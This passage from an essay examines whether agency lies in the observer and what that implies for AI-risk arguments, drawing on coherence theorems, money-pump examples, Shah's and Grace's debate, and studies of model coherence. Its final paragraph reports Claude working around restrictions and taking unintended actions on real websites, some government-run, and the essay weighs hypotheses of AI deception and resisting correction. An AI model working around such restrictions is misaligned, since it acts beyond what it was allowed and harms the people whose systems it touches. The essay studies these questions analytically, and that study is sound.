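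List also suggests how a realist about agency could still use Dennett's method. The success of intentional explanations could be evidence that a system is an agent without being what makes it one, much as a driving license is evidence that someone can drive. Shminux never considers this possibility, which would explain why observers who know different amounts often agree about which things are agents.

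List's treatment of simple machines is less convincing. He would not attribute free will to a chess computer or a thermostat, because a non-agential explanation is available and arguably simpler. For the chess computer, that explanation is a rule that assigns a next position to every position. But nobody could write out such a rule for all of chess without using the function by which the program scores its options, and List grants in a footnote that this may bring the goal back into the explanation. He adds that his conclusion could change for an AI system so complex that non-intentional explanations are practically infeasible. The attribution then depends partly on what the people explaining the system are able to do, which is fairly close to shminux's view.

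*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), by David Abel and colleagues, argues from the viewpoint of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference. The frame settles, for example, where the system ends and its surroundings begin, and what counts as its goal. This seems closer to shminux's view, but depending on a frame is different from depending on the observer's ignorance. A train's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but learning more about the train's engine doesn't change its speed in a given frame.

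*We are confused about agency* (2026) takes its title from a slogan common among researchers influenced by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and gives about 65% confidence that the slogan is wrong. It suggests that agency resembles biological life, which takes many forms through many mechanisms and may never have one neat theory. A commenter similarly thought of agents as an "empirical cluster" whose members tend to share properties such as learning and planning toward narrow targets. On this view, a thermostat is either a very weak agent or not one at all. The cluster view supports shminux's claim that agency comes in degrees, but gives the observer's ignorance no role.

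Another commenter in the 2026 thread asked whether anyone could rule out that physics itself is an agent. Physicists can often calculate an object's path by finding the one that minimizes a quantity called action, which makes it sound as if nature had a goal. The answer is similar to the one for the bubble. The least-action calculation gives the same path as the step-by-step one, so treating physics as an agent never improves a prediction.

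A third commenter argued that the separation between an agent and its surroundings exists only in people's models, which is close to what shminux had argued about reality in general. The reply was that this "proves too much", because it would apply equally to a chair and the floor. The bonds within a chair are much stronger than those between the chair and the floor, and far more information flows within each person's brain than between two people commenting on a website. People can draw boundaries wherever they like, but their predictions will be worse if they ignore these differences.

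## What the view implies for AI-risk arguments about utility maximizers

Many arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous treat it as an agent with goals of its own. Shminux doesn't conclude that there is no such agent for these arguments to be about, though that might seem to follow if calling something an agent only describes how an observer models it. Neither *Agency is bugs and uncertainty* nor its comment thread discusses utility functions, which assign numbers to outcomes to represent a set of preferences, or whether an AI's preferences must be consistent.

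The remark closest to this topic came from another commenter, dkirmani, in the discussion of John Wentworth's research plan. After shminux brought up bubbles that "maximize" their volume, dkirmani replied that anyone can fit a utility function to any sequence of actions, so utility functions have no real power to predict actions. They added that people are biased toward seeing agency in things like printers and the weather. Shminux might well agree with both points, but we can only infer what the 2015 view implies for arguments about utility maximizers.

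### From consistent choices to a dangerous goal

The argument at issue goes roughly like this:

1. An advanced AI will avoid inconsistencies that cost it things it values, because it or its developers will notice and fix them.
2. A system without such inconsistencies must act as an expected utility maximizer, which picks the action with the highest probability-weighted utility.
3. A powerful expected utility maximizer will pursue some goal in a wide range of situations, and will acquire resources to do so.
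4. That goal is unlikely to match ours exactly, so the AI will pursue it at our expense.

The second step relies on coherence arguments. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes these as arguments that an entity whose preferences violate the axioms of expected utility theory is susceptible to losing things it values.

The standard illustration is a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion, and will pay $1 to swap any pizza for one it prefers. It starts with a mushroom pizza and $10. It pays $1 for pineapple, $1 for onion and $1 for mushroom, and ends up with the pizza it started with and $7. Two more rounds would leave it with $1. No utility function represents these preferences, because onion would need a higher number than pineapple, pineapple a higher number than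 mushroom, and mushroom a higher number than onion. An agent that assigned 3 to onion, 2 to pineapple and 1 to mushroom would pay for two swaps and then stop, with $8 and its favorite pizza.

This shows what is wrong with circular preferences, but expected utility theory also requires completeness, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. *Why Not Subagents?* describes an agent that keeps anchovy pizza when it has anchovy and keeps mushroom when it has mushroom. Its preferences are incomplete, but nobody can pump money out of it because it refuses every swap.

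Wentworth gives a more realistic case in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an interview on an AI safety podcast. Nobody can extract free money from an ideal financial market, so the coherence theorems led him to expect that a market would have a utility function. He then found a contrary result in economics, the non-existence of a representative agent. For example, a market of two investors who trade only when both gain has no ranking of two outcomes when each investor prefers a different one.

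The general objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) is that no theorem proves that an agent will be liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available one never does worse and sometimes does better. People often cite theorems as proof of the claim. The best known of these theorems, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be represented by a utility function. It doesn't show that every agent violating the axioms is liable to pursue dominated strategies.

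An agent with incomplete preferences can still trade its way to a worse outcome. For example, it might prefer a large anchovy pizza to a small one but be unable to rank either against mushroom. It could swap the large anchovy for the mushroom, then the mushroom for the small anchovy, and end up worse off without making a swap it disliked. The post's author suggested preventing this with a rule never to choose anything worse than an option already turned down. A commenter who had written a book on money pumps objected that the large pizza is no longer available at the second swap, so the agent has no reason to care about it. That may be a good objection to calling the rule rational, but the second step of the risk argument is a prediction about what AI systems will do, and a system could follow the rule even if the rule isn't rational.

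Another commenter thought the title was wrong, since the theorems exist and clearly bear on coherence. They also asked for a concrete example of a highly capable and economically useful system with incomplete preferences. That seems a fair request, though the market in Wentworth's example is a partial answer.

### A utility function for any behavior

Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, mainly disputes the third step. He argues that even if an advanced AI must look like an expected utility maximizer, we can infer almost nothing from this about what it will do. He starts with a system's full policy, which specifies the action it takes after every possible history *h*. He then defines *U*(*h*, *a*) as 1 if the policy would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise. The system therefore gets the maximum utility at every step, whatever its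 policy is.

By this standard, even the agent that loses $3 on pizza is a perfect maximizer. It scores 1 for each of its three swaps, and no other sequence of choices would score more. The construction works because it assigns value to whole histories, including the agent's own actions. The money pump argument, in contrast, depends on the agent caring only about which pizza and how much money it has. Expected utility theory constrains behavior more when the outcomes are states of the world at a single moment, but Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI's preferences will take that form.

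Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A". Neither keeps making certain outcomes more likely as circumstances change, as a goal-directed system would, and it is hard to say what exploiting either would mean. Shah agrees that nobody would build such things, but that is a fact about what people want to build, and he treats the claim that humans are likely to build goal-directed systems as a separate argument for risk. Also, not every small error in a utility function leads to disaster. For example, a function over histories that wrongly gives a 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe leads only to a stubbed toe.

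Shah's claim is quite different from shminux's, though the two can sound alike because both make it seem easy to call something an agent. Shah's mathematical construction applies to every system and holds for every observer, whereas on shminux's view a given observer will see agency in some things and not in others, and will change their mind as they learn.

On shminux's view, an observer who knew enough to write down Shah's utility function for a system would not see that system as an agent. Writing the function requires knowing what the system would do in every situation. Only something like Omega knows that much, and on this view Omega sees no agency in people. It could write a utility function for every human being and still regard them all as automatons. A user swearing at a program they don't understand does see an agent, on this view, but couldn't write the program's utility function.

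*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) offers a way for agency to depend on the observer without making everything an agent. It accepts Shah's argument, but says that a system will seem goal-directed to someone if they can best predict it by modeling it as an expected utility maximizer. A short program that prints "twitch" over and over accurately predicts a robot that only twitches. A program that modeled the whole world and then picked the twitch with the highest utility would be much longer and predict no better. Treating a chess program as trying to win is usually the better way to predict it, as Dennett would expect.

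On this account, goal-directedness depends on the observer's abilities and purposes, but an observer is justified in seeing it when doing so predicts the system's behavior well. The post also suggests a version that depends less on the observer, in which a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it models it as a maximizer. Changing the programming language changes the lengths of such programs by at most a fixed amount, which would limit how much observers could disagree.

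### Can coherence still push a system toward goals?

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that coherence rules out no behavior, but thinks this matters less than which behaviors become more likely. She also argues that a system whose actual preferences conflict has a reason to change if it can notice the conflict and do something about it, even when an observer could construct a utility function that fits everything it has done.

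Her example is an assistant bot that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 membership offered. An outsider could say that the bot wanted exactly this sequence, or that it likes agreeing to things. But if the bot wants the user to have both a good membership and more money, it is wasting $52 a year by its own standards. Correcting its preferences would change what it buys.

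Grace expects corrections of this kind to leave a system close to where it started, but less conflicted. If it values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to come to prefer one elaborate sequence of trades. A system that wastes less has more effect on the world, so it will probably become more goal-directed. She doesn't claim that this force is strong. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, and have not. The argument may not apply to a system without anything like preferences.

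In reply, Shah agreed that the argument works for a system that already cares about fairly simple things. But he thought this assumed goal-directedness from the start, and he still maintained that intelligence and coherence alone do not show that a system cares about anything. The two seem to disagree less about the logic than about which systems are worth discussing. Grace's argument is more relevant to an AI trained to complete tasks, and Shah's is more relevant to claims about every possible superintelligence.

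A deflationary view of agency seems to pose a problem for Grace, because she needs to distinguish preferences a system has from preferences an onlooker reads into it. She illustrates the difference with two parked cars. The couple in one are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but only the second is likely to drive off once the argument ends. Someone who shares shminux's outlook could make the same prediction from what is going on inside the cars, without calling either one an agent. Similarly, a program with a routine that detects conflicting valuations and rewrites them will run that routine whether or not anyone calls the program an agent.

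### Does less agency mean less danger?

Even if agency is in the observer and an AI's goals are an illusion, the AI could still be dangerous. A tornado can kill a meteorologist who knows it has no goals as easily as a driver who thinks it is hunting them. If the fourth step of the risk argument comes true, people will lose the same things whether or not they describe the AI as having goals of its own.

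The view is also awkward to use as reassurance about AI risk. Shminux thought a superintelligence would see no agency in us. By the same reasoning, a system that models people much better than they model it will often surprise them, so they should see more agency in it than they do in current software. Its designers might know every number in its network and still be unable to predict what it will do next. If shminux is right about when people see agency, AI should look more like an agent as it outgrows their understanding, at least until their methods for interpreting it catch up.

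But seeing agency in a system is also poor evidence that it is dangerous. In a reply to the 2019 comment on his post, Shah apparently pointed out that many of his relatives treat their laptops as if they were pursuing goals. For someone without technical knowledge, that may be the best model available. He asked, "Should they worry that their laptops are going to take over the world?" One might reply that the danger comes from how powerful the optimization is, since a mouse also pursues goals and threatens nobody. That seems right, but power is a property of the mouse or the machine, and an onlooker's impression is a bad way to measure it.

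Shah makes a more general version of the point in a comment on jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), a post about Dennett's intentional stance. Shah mostly accepts the stance as an explanation of the human concept of agency, but denies that it can be the foundation of an argument for AI risk. The argument would be that an AI will do something new once people deploy it, and that this could lead to human extinction. Treating the AI as an agent may have predicted its behavior well so far, but only in situations that didn't involve human extinction. Shah says that to explain why the method should keep working in a situation that does, people need something else, such as details of how the system works inside, extrapolation from measured trends, or analysis of the kinds of behavior that training tends to produce.

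jbkjr replied that the stance still helps to say what is missing. If an agent is something whose behavior the intentional stance predicts, then the question for AI risk is what it is about these systems that would make the prediction hold in unfamiliar situations. Shah agreed.

Shminux's version supports a risk argument even less than Dennett's account, which at least gives the observer a successful model and lets them ask how far it extends. For shminux, an observer sees an agent because they have no useful model, so they have nothing to extrapolate. They might still have reason for caution, since someone who can't predict a powerful system can't rule out that it will do harm. But being unable to predict the system is no reason to expect that it will gather resources or resist correction in particular.

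A commenter on the 2019 post raised a practical difficulty that applies to any account of this kind. Suppose developers want to know whether a proposed AI might deceive them and later turn on them. Under the account, they should find out whether a utility maximizer is the most efficient model of the system. That requires working out how the system behaves or examining its structure, and by then they could probably answer their original question directly.

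### Are AI models becoming more coherent?

The kind of evidence Shah asks for has started to appear, though it is mixed. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from 500 short descriptions of possible events, and fitted a utility function to each model's answers. The larger and more capable the model, the better a single utility function fitted its choices. Circular preferences, which make the pizza agent exploitable, fell below 1% in the largest models. The value these models gave to a gamble also came closer to the probability-weighted average of the values of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires.

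The function assigns one number to each outcome and can fail to fit, so fitting it isn't the empty exercise that Shah describes. Random answers, for example, would produce many circular preferences. But the prompts asked models to choose one of two options, so a model with gaps in its preferences, like the agent that never trades anchovy for mushroom, could reveal them only by wavering between the two. The experiment also mostly measured what models say they prefer. When the researchers checked open-ended decisions, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time, so the function failed to predict many of their choices.

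The result is awkward for shminux for a different reason. As models grew more capable, their choices between these outcomes became easier to predict from a simple description of what they value. A follower of Dennett would say that the larger models had come to look more like agents, but shminux's original claim implies that anyone who has the fitted function should see less agency in them.

Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied models' mistakes instead of their preferences. They ran models repeatedly on the same tasks, including science questions and programming problems, and divided the errors into bias, the part that recurs from run to run, and variance, the part that changes. A model that consistently pursued the wrong thing would show bias. They defined incoherence as variance's share of the total error, and found that it rose the longer models spent reasoning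 and acting. Larger models were often more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but less coherent in several settings.

If this pattern continues, accidents from advanced AI might look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as models become more reliable. Suppose a small model has 40 units of error from bias and 10 from variance, and a larger one has 5 of each. The larger model's incoherence is 50%, compared with 20% for the small one, although its total error is four-fifths lower and its variance is half as large. Random mistakes are also compatible with having a goal, just as a chess player who blunders unpredictably is still trying to win.

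The two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest, since a model could rank outcomes consistently and still be erratic at bringing them about. Both tested models that newer ones have since surpassed, and neither shows what a much more capable system would do with real opportunities to gain power.

A more recent case shows how the choice of description can affect what we expect an AI to do next. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A programmer in shminux's post would call this a bug, while a user might say that Claude was determined to finish the job. If the fault lies in one particular response to one kind of restriction,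 blocking the workaround should solve the problem, but if Claude reliably finds ways to complete its tasks, it will probably look for another route. Anthropic could find out which is true by blocking the workaround in a test and watching what Claude does next.
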